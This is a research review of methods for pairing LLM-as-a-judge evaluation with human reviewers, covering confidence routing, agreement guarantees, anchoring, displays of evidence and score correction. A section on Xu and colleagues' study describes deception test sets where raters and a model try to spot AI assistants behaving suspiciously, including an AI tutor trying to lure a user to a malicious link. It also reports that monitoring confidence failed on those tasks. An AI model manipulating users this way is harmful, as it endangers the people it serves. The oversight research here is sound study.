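The model alone gets 881 verdicts right. The best threshold is 75%, where people take over 150 replies and the total rises by 17 to 898. The first 50 reviews add nine correct verdicts and the next 100 add only eight, so an organisation short of reviewers might stop at a threshold of 60%. An organisation more worried about missed dangers than false alarms could set a higher threshold for "safe" verdicts than for "unsafe" ones.

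The threshold then needs to be tested on items that weren't used to choose it, like any rule picked from many candidates. Xu and colleagues set thresholds on 40% of their items and reported results on the other 60%.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed agreement rate

A user may want a promise instead of a best guess, for example that people would agree with at least 90% of the verdicts the model keeps. Jung and colleagues' method provides one in this form:

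P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ

Here λ is the threshold, α is the rate of disagreement the user will tolerate, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails because the calibration items were unrepresentative.

The method starts with a very strict threshold and loosens it step by step. At each step it counts how often the judge disagrees with the human majority on the calibration items the judge would keep, and calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. It stops at the last threshold where that limit is no more than α. With α and δ both at 0.1, a judge that keeps 200 calibration items may disagree with people on at most 14 of them, or 7%. If it keeps only 50, it may disagree on at most one. The guarantee requires this margin below 10%, which shrinks as the calibration set grows.

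When the judge declines an item, the item goes to a stronger model, and it is left unjudged only if every model declines it. Jung and colleagues tried a chain of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbot answers. GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the chain judged 63% of the items and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, consistent with the method's guarantee. Only 17.5% of those verdicts came from GPT-4.

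Simpler rules did much worse. Keeping every verdict on which GPT-4 reported a probability of at least 85% met the target in 0.1% of the splits. Choosing the threshold that just reached 85% on the calibration items met the target in 54%.

Badshah and colleagues relax the guarantee so that the judge can keep more items. Their error limit holds on average over many calibration sets, instead of holding for nine in ten of them. In the example with 200 kept items, it would allow 19 errors instead of 14. In their tests at a 10% limit, the actual error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%.

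These guarantees have limits that matter to anyone who buys a product on the strength of one:

- They promise agreement with the labels, so they carry over any mistakes that the human raters made.
- They cover the average of the kept items. A judge could meet a 90% target while agreeing with people on only 70% of the items in one language.
- New items must resemble the calibration items. Jung and colleagues' guarantee survived a test in which the answers came from different chatbots, but that is a mild change compared with a new subject or a writer who is trying to fool the judge.
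- Most of the work concerns choices between two answers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes all earlier guarantees as restricted to such pairs. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which gives uncertain items a second kind of evaluation before the judge declines them, leaves graded and subjective judgements to future work. An exam board therefore cannot simply apply these results to essay marks.

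They also don't cover what happens to the remaining items once people get them. In Jung and colleagues' data, 90% of human raters agreed with the majority on the items the chain judged, but only 82% did on the items it declined. The items that reach people are harder for people too, so a single reviewer's verdict on them is less reliable than usual.

### A case where routing worked

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested routing on the task of judging whether sentences were factually accurate, using 1,918 sentences from Google Gemini's replies to users. They trained a model to split a sentence into its claims, search the web and quote evidence. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. They used the share of outputs that matched this verdict as the confidence score.

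The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies, and each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time and their majority vote 80.6%. The model was more accurate than either, at 87.7%.

People were nevertheless better than the model on the sentences where it was unsure. At a threshold of 0.62, 280 sentences (14.6% of the total) went to people. The human majority was right on 71.3% of them and the model on 60.5%. Using the human verdict on these sentences therefore adds about 1.6 points (14.6% × 10.8 points), which brings the combination to 89.3%. People corrected about 30 more errors than they introduced.

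This is real complementarity, and the difference from the model alone was statistically significant (p = 0.012). But Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold because it was among the best on the same 1,918 sentences, which slightly inflates the result. The gain does not seem to be just luck, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the model, and the combination reached 90.3% at the same threshold when a more practised group rated the sentences later. In an intermediate round, giving raters the model's search results and quoted evidence had raised the combination to 91.3%.

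The size of the gain also depended on having several ratings per sentence. In another round, single unaided raters were right on 69.3% of the routed sentences. That accuracy would give a gain of about 1.3 points, which is still most of the benefit, with much less labour.

### A case where it gained almost nothing

Xu and colleagues tried the same idea on a much wider range of work. They collected 1,886 questions from nine datasets covering specialist knowledge, factual research, long documents and deception. In the deception tasks, the rater reads a transcript and decides whether an AI assistant is behaving suspiciously. GPT-5 mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence. The 420 human participants were again from Prolific, and the researchers took the majority of three answers per question. They left one dataset out of the routing test because the model answered 98.3% of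 its questions correctly.

They compared four rules. The simplest sends an item to people when the model's confidence is below a threshold. Two others do the same but return to the model's answer if the person is also unsure, or is less sure than the model. The last rule has no threshold and always takes the more confident side, so it needs a human answer to everything. The table gives results on the 952 test items for the rule that keeps the model's answer unless the model is unsure and the person is confident:

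| Dataset | Items | People | Model | With routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (factual questions) | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| QuALITY (long texts) | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
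| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The overall gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions, three of them from FACTS Search. Xu and colleagues calculate that their test had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, barely more than the 5% false-positive rate. The result is therefore compatible with no gain.

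One reason is that people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing would have added only about nine points. The larger failure is that routing achieved only about a twentieth of that gain. The model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, so the routing rules had little basis for choosing between its verdict and a person's.

This seems to conflict with the AUROC of about 0.8 for the same model's stated confidence. That figure comes from 191 questions that mix very hard datasets with easier ones, and a model can score well on such a mixture just by being less confident on the hard datasets. Xu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each dataset or group of similar ones, so their routing needed confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones within a dataset. On the deception tasks, confidence did not separate them at all,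 and calibration cannot fix that. None of the 39 versions of the confidence score they tried had an AUROC noticeably above 0.5, and on SHADE-Arena the model was confidently wrong about 40% of the time.

The type of item may be a better guide than confidence to whose verdict should count. In Hidden Agenda, people caught social manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation towards someone's email address, while the model caught technical threats such as disguised links. In FACTS Search, all 12 questions that only people got right needed a single lookup, and the model was better at chaining several facts. These patterns come from small numbers of items that the researchers examined afterwards, so they still need testing. The room for improvement in SHADE-Arena may be smaller than it appears. People and the model disagreed on about 60% of those transcripts, but people did worse than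 a coin flip on a yes-or-no question, so many of the cases where only they were right may have been luck.

### Two ways of helping people with the uncertain items

Xu and colleagues also tested whether assistance makes people more useful on the items that reach them. They took the questions with the lowest confidence in each dataset and reported results on 122 of them. The model was right on 37.7% of these questions and individual people on 28.4%.

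With top-2 assistance, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose to 38.3%, just above the model's. Most of the improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the model had got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. They also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct. Routing relies on people to correct the model, but this form of help mainly led them to agree with it.

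The other method, subtask delegation, split each question into about nine smaller ones. The model answered each of these and stated its confidence. People had to answer any on which its confidence was below 80%, and the model then assembled a final answer. Xu and colleagues write that both methods improved human accuracy on these items, but their detailed results show that accuracy fell from 28.4% to 26.3% with subtask delegation.

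The average covers large differences between tasks. The majority's score on factual questions rose from 45% to 55%, because people could look up one missing fact at a time. On long texts it rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the model had answered nearly all of those subtasks itself and scored 62.5% alone, so people contributed almost nothing. On graduate-level science the score fell from 50% to 8.3%.

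All 17 final answers on deception were wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model split the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and cats. None involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a person who answered every subtask perfectly would still have missed the deception.

Across the full test set, routing with top-2 assistance also gained 0.4 points over the model, and routing with subtask delegation gained 0.3. Neither improved on routing with unaided people.

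### Why the two studies differ

The formula for the gain explains most of the difference. On the items where the model's confidence was lowest, Jain and colleagues' raters outscored it by 10.8 points. In Xu and colleagues' study, the majority verdict of unaided people was right on 35.2% of such items and the model on 37.7%, so sending all of them to people would have lowered the score.

Several things contributed to this. The model led people by 7 points overall in the factual claims study and by 19 in the other. A careful person with a search engine can check a claim, while many of Xu and colleagues' questions needed a chemist or a physicist. Jain and colleagues also had more ratings per item and a confidence score from a model they had trained for the task.

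The one dataset that closely resembles theirs, FACTS Search, gained the same 1.6 points, though that gain amounts to only three questions. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. Routing seems to work for tasks where ordinary reviewers can find the answer and the model is less confident when it is wrong. It might also work on harder material with expert reviewers, but neither study tested them.

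### Weighting both verdicts instead of choosing one

Routing discards one side's verdict on every item. The alternative is to collect both and weight each by its confidence, which Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, did with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. For a choice between two options, the probability that the first is correct is:

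P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β_H x_H + β_M x_M))

The size of x_H is the person's confidence, and x_H is positive if they chose the first option and negative if they chose the second. x_M is the same measure for the model. The weights β_H and β_M are estimated from items with known answers, and a rater whose confidence predicts accuracy well gets a larger weight. β₀ allows for one option being correct more often than the other.

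Suppose the fitted weights are 0.02 for the person and 0.03 for the model, β₀ is zero, and both report confidence out of 100. The person chooses the first option with a confidence of 90, which contributes 1.8. The model chooses the second with a confidence of 40, which contributes −1.2. The sum is 0.6, so the first option has a 65% chance of being correct and the person's verdict is used, even though the model has the larger weight.

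Yáñez and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts, each made up of a real abstract and one whose results GPT-4 had altered. The 171 human experts were slightly less accurate than three versions of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. Adding a person still improved all seven possible teams of one, two or three models. The researchers chose models with only a small lead because a person can add little to a far superior one. It is still unknown whether the method would help with a current model.

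Weighting uses more of the evidence, but it saves no labour because it needs a human verdict on every item. A sensible compromise is to route first, then weight both verdicts on the items sent to people, since the model has already judged those.

### Choosing a model that knows when it does not know

Routing depends on recognising the items a model is unsure about, and models differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer when they lack the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures this with factual questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A model with a rate of 10% gives a wrong answer to one in ten of the questions it fails to get fully right, and mostly declines to answer the rest.

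In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. For GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting it was 51%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol it was 92%. The OpenAI figures date from September, before Artificial Analysis revised its questions, so small differences between them and the Gemini figures mean little. But the gap between 4% and 51% is too large to ignore. Out of 100 questions that each model fails to get right, Argon would give a wrong answer to 4 and Astra to 51.

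The test measures factual recall, so a model that guesses on trivia may still judge essays with suitable caution. Routing is still possible when the rate is high, because repeated samples can expose confident guesses. The figures are most useful for choosing which judges to test on one's own items. An organisation should also set its threshold again after a change as large as the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

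Models guess partly because of how people grade them. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that if a wrong answer is penalized no more than a blank, a model does best by attempting every question. A pipeline that lets the judge answer "cannot tell" removes that incentive.

### Why some confident verdicts must still go to people

A confidence threshold lets people check the model's low-confidence errors but not its high-confidence ones. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that their model was wrong on about 236 sentences. Around 111 of these were among the 280 sent to people. The other 125, more than half, were above the threshold, so nobody would have checked them.

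If people see only the doubtful items, the organisation also can no longer check the threshold. All its new human labels come from below the threshold, so they can't show whether accuracy above it has fallen from 92% to 80%. The deception results show how bad this could be, since a model can be confidently wrong on the items that matter most.

The remedy is to send people a random selection of the confident verdicts, without telling them which items those are. It has to be random because reviewers who choose for themselves will pick items that look odd, and a confident error may look ordinary. The number to check depends on how precisely the error rate needs to be known. If a check of 82 confident verdicts finds six errors, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. With 23 errors in 300, the range narrows to about 5% to 11%.

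These checks need better judges than the routed items do. Above the threshold, Jain and colleagues' model was right about 92% of the time and the human majority about 82%. When they disagreed on these items, the majority was wrong more often, so letting ordinary reviewers overrule the model would have added errors. An expert should review the disagreements in the random selection, along with some of the agreements.

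## What to show the human reviewer, and how over-reliance arises

A reviewer who receives a doubtful item can judge it alone or with access to some of the model's work. That work may contain a fact the reviewer would have missed, but a wrong verdict from the model may lead the reviewer to change a correct one.

Over-reliance means following a model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. Average accuracy can hide both, because gains on some items offset losses on others. If the model is right on a share *r* of the items, then:

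change in accuracy = *r* × (gain where the model is right) − (1 − *r*) × (loss where the model is wrong)

Suppose the model is right on 60 of 100 items. On those 60, its advice raises reviewers' accuracy from 70% to 85%, which adds nine correct verdicts. On the other 40, it lowers their accuracy from 60% to 40%, so they judge 16 items correctly instead of 24. The total still rises by one, so the advice looks harmless if only overall accuracy is measured.

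### How a verdict seen first changes one's own

Anchoring can affect even people who examine an item carefully and don't mean to defer to the model. Suppose a teacher who would have given an essay 5 out of 6 sees that a model gave it 3, and moves 30% of the way towards that mark, to 4.4. The gap between the two marks shrinks from 2 points to 1.4. If the exam board calls in an adjudicator only for gaps above 1.5 points, it will miss a disagreement that it would have caught if the teacher had marked the essay without seeing the model's mark.

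A reviewer may also accept a verdict to save effort. If a proper check takes five minutes and the model is wrong on one item in 50, finding each mistake takes more than four hours, so skipping the checks can seem reasonable, especially under a deadline.

High agreement with a model does not show which of these is happening, or whether anything is wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a program that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Such high agreement could reflect deference, but careful officials would also agree with the program most of the time if it rates most prisoners as low risk and is usually right about them.

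### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

To measure the effect of seeing an AI's verdict first, Agudo and colleagues gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases, each with testimony that pointed towards guilt or innocence. An invented AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and on the last case it contradicted the testimony. About half of the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, and the others judged it afterwards. Everyone could also confirm or change the AI's rating.

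On the case that the AI got wrong, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating gave the answer that the testimony supported, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first. After the first group saw the wrong rating, its share of correct answers fell to 43.2%, which was not reliably higher than the other group's 34.2% at the same step.

Of the 150 people who saw the AI's wrong answer, only 25 adopted it, while 58 gave the right answer. The remaining 67 must have chosen "medium", the only other option, which neither the testimony nor the AI supported. Some would have chosen it without seeing the AI's answer, but the pattern fits anchoring better than blind acceptance.

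In a preregistered second experiment, 260 people rated guilt from 0 to 100 in nine cases, three of which came with a wrong AI rating. When the testimony pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, the average rating was 18.1 among people who judged before seeing the AI's rating and 28.2 among those who saw it first. When the testimony pointed to guilt but the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. The AI's mistakes moved ratings by about 10 points, and most people stayed on the right side of the scale. Once both groups had seen the AI's ratings, they again did about equally well. Only 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of the others were right on all three cases where the AI was wrong.

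Seeing a correct rating first helped people in the smaller experiment. Of those who saw one, 63.2% judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged alone. There was no reliable benefit in the larger experiment.

Some earlier research gives more support to judging first. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who had to answer before seeing wrong AI advice did better than those who saw the advice first, though it still influenced them somewhat. The results may differ because the tasks differ, and the participants in the criminal cases were laypeople who did not know how often the AI was wrong.

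Agudo and colleagues in effect recommend the second-reader arrangement, in which someone else settles any disagreement between the person and the AI. If the same person instead gives a first verdict and can then revise it, an independent verdict stays on record, but the final one may be no better.

### When several answers are reasonable

Influence is harder to spot when people can reasonably disagree than in the criminal cases, where the testimony showed which answer was right. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 people labelled quotes from community conversations by theme. The main set had 200 quotes from New Yorkers about Covid-19 and vaccination, and 20 possible labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people read each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

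One group worked without help. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions and 81% to 87% when they did, depending on the display. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to a high of 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

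Some of this shift may be justified, because people with 20 labels to consider may overlook a theme that they would accept if someone pointed it out. Without expert answers, the experiment could not distinguish useful reminders from undue influence. The participants also failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, so they had not stopped reading.

The shift still makes the labels useless for testing GPT-4. Schroeder and colleagues scored the model with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the labels that people chose and adds few others. The same model scored 0.47 against labels from people who worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Taking suggestions from a different model might not solve this, because GPT-4's labels matched those of the open model Llama 3.1 better (0.62) than those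 of people who worked alone.

The suggestions could also change what a researcher concludes from the conversations. People working alone found four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, making this the least common personal motive. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as plain text, the count was 19, and the motive tied for second most common.

People took an average of 54 seconds per quote alone and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, though part of the extra time went on a question about how useful the suggestions were. With the suggestions, they mostly felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. An organisation that asked its reviewers whether the tool was helping would therefore get mostly positive answers. It would also see reviewers agree with one another more often, because they had all read the same suggestions.

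### Evidence without the verdict

In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, a routing step sent people the sentences the model was unsure about. The study also tested what those people should see. The model's output had five parts: search results, quoted evidence, reasoning about each claim, verdicts and a confidence score. Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, and eight saw different selections of these parts. The last saw two versions of the output, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

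The main comparison covers the 280 sentences that the routing step sent to people. The model was right on only about 60% of them, fewer than unaided people, so to be useful it had to help people who were already more accurate than it was.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
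| Search results only | 68.7% | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing arguments | 64.9% | No reliable change | No reliable change |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives the average without help as 69.3% instead of 67.3%, but 67.3% fits the breakdown.

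When raters saw only the evidence, they did better where the model was right and no worse where it was wrong. A quotation can help a rater even when the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts helped more where the model was right, but where it was wrong, raters gave about a quarter fewer correct verdicts than they would have without help. By the formula above, this display gained about nine points and lost between six and seven.

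The usual precautions did not prevent this. The raters had read that the assistant was still learning and could be wrong, and its predicted verdicts carried the same warning. Some also saw the model's confidence, which never exceeded 62% on these sentences, but they still did worse than unaided raters where the model was wrong.

Saved effort does not seem to fully explain over-reliance either. All nine forms of help made raters slower. In a further test, Jain and colleagues offered to double the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% right. The bonus raised unaided accuracy from about 61% to 67% on the sentences that the model had got wrong, but raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

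If the rates in the table held for sentences on which the model is more reliable, the fuller display, which includes the model's verdict, would be the best choice only when the model was right about 74% to 76% of the time. Below that range, raters would do better with evidence alone, and above it, the model alone would beat raters with either display. This is a rough calculation, since people's accuracy probably changes as the sentences get easier.

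The advantage of showing evidence alone is less certain than the table suggests. Its p-value against unaided raters was 0.023, but a strict correction for testing nine displays would require a value below about 0.006. Evidence alone was reliably better than the opposing arguments and a verdict with a confidence score, but not reliably better than the other displays.

### How practice changed the result

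Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with the evidence display and took a majority vote on each sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the whole pipeline's accuracy from 89.3% with unaided people to 91.3%.

However, this round was open to people who had taken part before, while the unaided figure came from the first round. Individual raters with evidence averaged 75.1% on the 280 sentences. In a later round, when the pool had more practice, raters with no help averaged 74.1%. Practice may therefore explain much of the improvement attributed to the evidence.

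The later round supports this reading, because it tested practised raters with and without help at the same time. The pipeline reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw evidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When raters saw the fullest display, which included the reasoning, verdicts and confidence, their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences fell from 74.1% to 70.0%, and the pipeline dropped to 88.9%.

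One likely reason is that the raters had improved while the assistant had not. Skilled raters make fewer mistakes for good advice to correct, and bad advice can overturn more of their correct verdicts. The assistant was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. A current model would give better advice, but people could beat it on fewer sentences.

A display that helps new reviewers may stop helping them after a few months, or even hinder them. An organisation should repeat its test once reviewers have settled into the job, and again when it changes the model.

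### Ignoring good advice

People can also rely too little on a model. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw the model's reasoning and its correct verdict still gave the wrong answer about one time in seven. On the sentences where the model was right, raters who saw opposing arguments or only search results did no better than unaided raters, and may have ignored the material.

Under-reliance is also a problem among experts. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, background information about the patient, or both. The background information improved their performance on average, but the predictions did not.

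The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although a person and an AI can both misread the same shadow on a scan. Telling the radiologists to trust the AI more would correct only the first mistake. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid both mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

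### When the advice carries an AI label

A reviewer's response may also depend on who they think gave the advice. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10. They also saw which of the five answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair grade, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an algorithm had. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

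When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' grades were an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade if they thought the 5 came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an algorithm. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the algorithm label added 0.30 points to that distance (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), which the paper reports as a 22% increase.

When the 5 was too generous, the averages were 1.93 with the colleague label and 1.81 with the algorithm label, with no reliable difference. The interval for that difference is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but a joint analysis of the two versions suggests that the label matters more when the grade is harsh.

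Teachers corrected an unfairly low grade less when they thought an algorithm had given it, so the experiment does not show that they distrust AI. But the label's effect was small compared with the error that remained under either label. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the low grade, a 5, their own grades were nearly half as far from the fair grade as the 5 was. It is unclear how much of that error comes from anchoring, because no group graded the exercise without seeing the 5.

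Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took a harsh AI grade as a sign of competence. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated human graders as more able than algorithms in both versions. The teachers also gave these opinions after choosing their grades, so they may have been justifying those choices.

The label had a clear effect among younger teachers, those with higher degrees and those confident with technology, but not among the others. Although the differences between the groups are uncertain, they give an organisation no reason to assume that reviewers comfortable with technology will be better at catching its errors.

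### Dietz's warnings and her remedy

Laura Dietz, a co-author of the earlier work on circular grading in search contests, argues that the two usual ways of adding people to AI evaluation both waste their expertise. In the first, people correct a model's verdicts, but they may approve them without proper checking. If the organisation then uses their corrections to improve the model, it feeds the model's own errors back into it. In the second, people grade alone, which avoids anchoring but leaves them without support. A single score for a long answer is also hard to give consistently and hard for others to interpret.

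The evidence for rubber-stamping is weaker than Dietz's argument suggests. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, the University of New Hampshire essay that sets out the two warnings, cites Agudo and colleagues as showing that people usually agree blindly with a wrong verdict. But in their first experiment, only about one in six people accepted the wrong verdict, and the usual effect was to move people's judgements partway towards it. The essay also states that time pressure makes rubber-stamping worse. That is plausible, but none of the experiments above varied how much time people had.

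The remedy is to change what each side does. In Dietz (2026), *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, people decide what information a good answer should contain, and the model searches the answers for it. Dietz calls each such piece of information a nugget. Her prototype works as follows:

1. An expert reads answers from several AI systems in random order, without knowing which system wrote which. In Dietz's example, the question concerns avocado farming in Mexico. The expert highlights a sentence about criminal groups and types a short note that the crop's popularity has increased crime.

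2. The model turns the highlighted text and the note into a precise question, such as how rising demand for avocados has contributed to crime in Mexico. The expert can edit the wording, but the model may not propose nuggets of its own.

3. The expert marks the nugget as something an answer must have, something it should have or something it should avoid.

4. The model shows which answers match the nugget, with quotations and a grade of up to 5 for how fully each one covers it. If the wording is so broad that every answer matches, or so narrow that none does, the expert changes it.

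5. The model checks every answer against every nugget, and the software combines the grades into a score for each system. The expert then looks for signs of trouble, such as a system that ranks low because the list left out useful information it had provided.

Unlike a single score, this lets anyone who disputes a result see which nugget an answer missed and who decided that it mattered. The expert also forms a view before seeing any help from the model, so they have no verdict to anchor on.

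The design has its own weaknesses. An expert who builds the list by reading AI answers may not think of important information that all the systems left out. In the final step, the expert compares the ranking with their own impression of the systems and can change how much each category counts, so someone who expects a particular system to win could adjust the weights until it does. Dietz presents a prototype but no user trial, so there is no evidence yet that the design gives more accurate results than the two methods she criticises.

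Indirect evidence on splitting up the grading task is mixed. In Arnal and colleagues' study of business questions, giving experts a checklist written for each question made them agree more, which supports splitting up the task for human graders. RAND, an American research institute, found that model graders did consistently worse with the criteria broken into parts than with one complete rubric. Matching against a list of items showed no general advantage, though it may help small models or tasks with long lists of criteria. Dietz's method relies on a model for the matching, so anyone who adopts it should compare the model's matches with a person's on a sample of answers.

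### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record a verdict before showing advice | The first verdict escapes the AI's influence. In Agudo and colleagues' experiments, the advantage disappeared once people saw wrong advice | A full human judgement of every item, and a further person if someone else settles disagreements |
| Show evidence without a verdict | Helped new raters in Jain and colleagues' study and did no harm where the model was wrong. No clear benefit for practised raters | A model that can find and quote sources, and more time per item |
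| Show opposing arguments | No over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' study, but no benefit either | Two model outputs and the most text to read |
| Let people set the criteria and the model match them | No user trial of Dietz's tool. Checklists help people agree, but split criteria can make model graders less accurate | Expert time for each question, which pays off when many answers share one list |

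Opposing arguments may deserve a better test than the one Jain and colleagues ran. They had not trained their model to argue both sides, and raters had twice as much text to read as with the next longest display. Their review of earlier work suggests debate helps mainly when the AI has information the person lacks. Xu and colleagues tested top-2 assistance, which shows people a model's two most likely answers, and found that it mostly led people to agree with the model.

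For most pipelines, a sensible starting point is to show reviewers the search results and quotations but withhold the model's verdict until they have recorded their own. No experiment here tested that exact combination, but the quotations supply facts, and the recorded verdict preserves an opinion to compare with the model's. If the purpose is to measure the model, reviewers should see none of its work, because even a well-chosen quotation can steer them towards the model's answer.

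An organisation can test its display by hiding the model's help on a random share of items. It then compares reviewers' accuracy with and without help, separately for items the model got right and wrong, using reference labels from people who have not seen the model's work. Real mistakes may be too rare for this comparison. A model that is wrong on one item in 20 makes only about 25 mistakes in 500 items, and reviewers would have to judge half of those without help.

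*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a catalogue of ways AI evaluation fails, recommends inserting deliberately wrong verdicts and rewarding reviewers who catch them. The organisation has to remove these verdicts before anyone uses the results. It should also model them on mistakes the system really makes, since a reviewer who catches an absurd score may still miss a plausible one.

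## Correcting a model's average scores with a human-graded sample

Better displays and routing reduce mistakes in individual verdicts, but many organisations only need an overall figure, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct. A human-graded sample is enough to correct a model's estimate of that figure, and there are several formulas for doing it.

### How a judge's errors shift an average

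Suppose an LLM judge passes 90% of correct answers (a sensitivity of 0.9) and fails 70% of incorrect ones (a specificity of 0.7). If 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge passes 540 of those and 120 of the 400 incorrect ones, so it reports a score of 66% when the true score is 60%.

If *b* is the true share of correct answers, *p* the sensitivity and *q* the specificity, the share that the judge reports, *r*, is on average:

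r = bp + (1 − b)(1 − q)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this judge overstates true scores below 75% and understates those above it. At 75%, its wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out. The judge therefore makes systems look more alike than they are. If one system gets 30% of its answers right and another gets 90%, the judge reports 48% and 84%, which shrinks a 60-point gap to 36. Scoring more answers makes the reported scores more precise but doesn't remove this error.

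### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rearranging the equation gives the true share. The right-hand side equals *b*(*p* + *q* − 1) + (1 − *q*), so subtracting (1 − *q*) and dividing by (*p* + *q* − 1) leaves *b*:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6 = 60%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

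The bottom of the fraction is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Dividing by a small J magnifies every chance error in the top of the fraction, and there are several, because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from the human-graded sample. If the judge alone scores *n* answers, and people grade *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ incorrect ones, the variance of the corrected share is:

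variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − b)² q(1 − q)/m₀ + b² p(1 − p)/m₁] / (p + q − 1)²

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. With 1,000 model-scored answers and 200 human labels, 100 on correct answers and 100 on incorrect ones, the margin is about ±10 points. Grading 200 random answers by hand, without the judge, would give about ±7, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise. Even an unlimited number of model-scored answers would only reduce the margin to about ±8. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the margin would be about ±5, which is better than hand grading alone.

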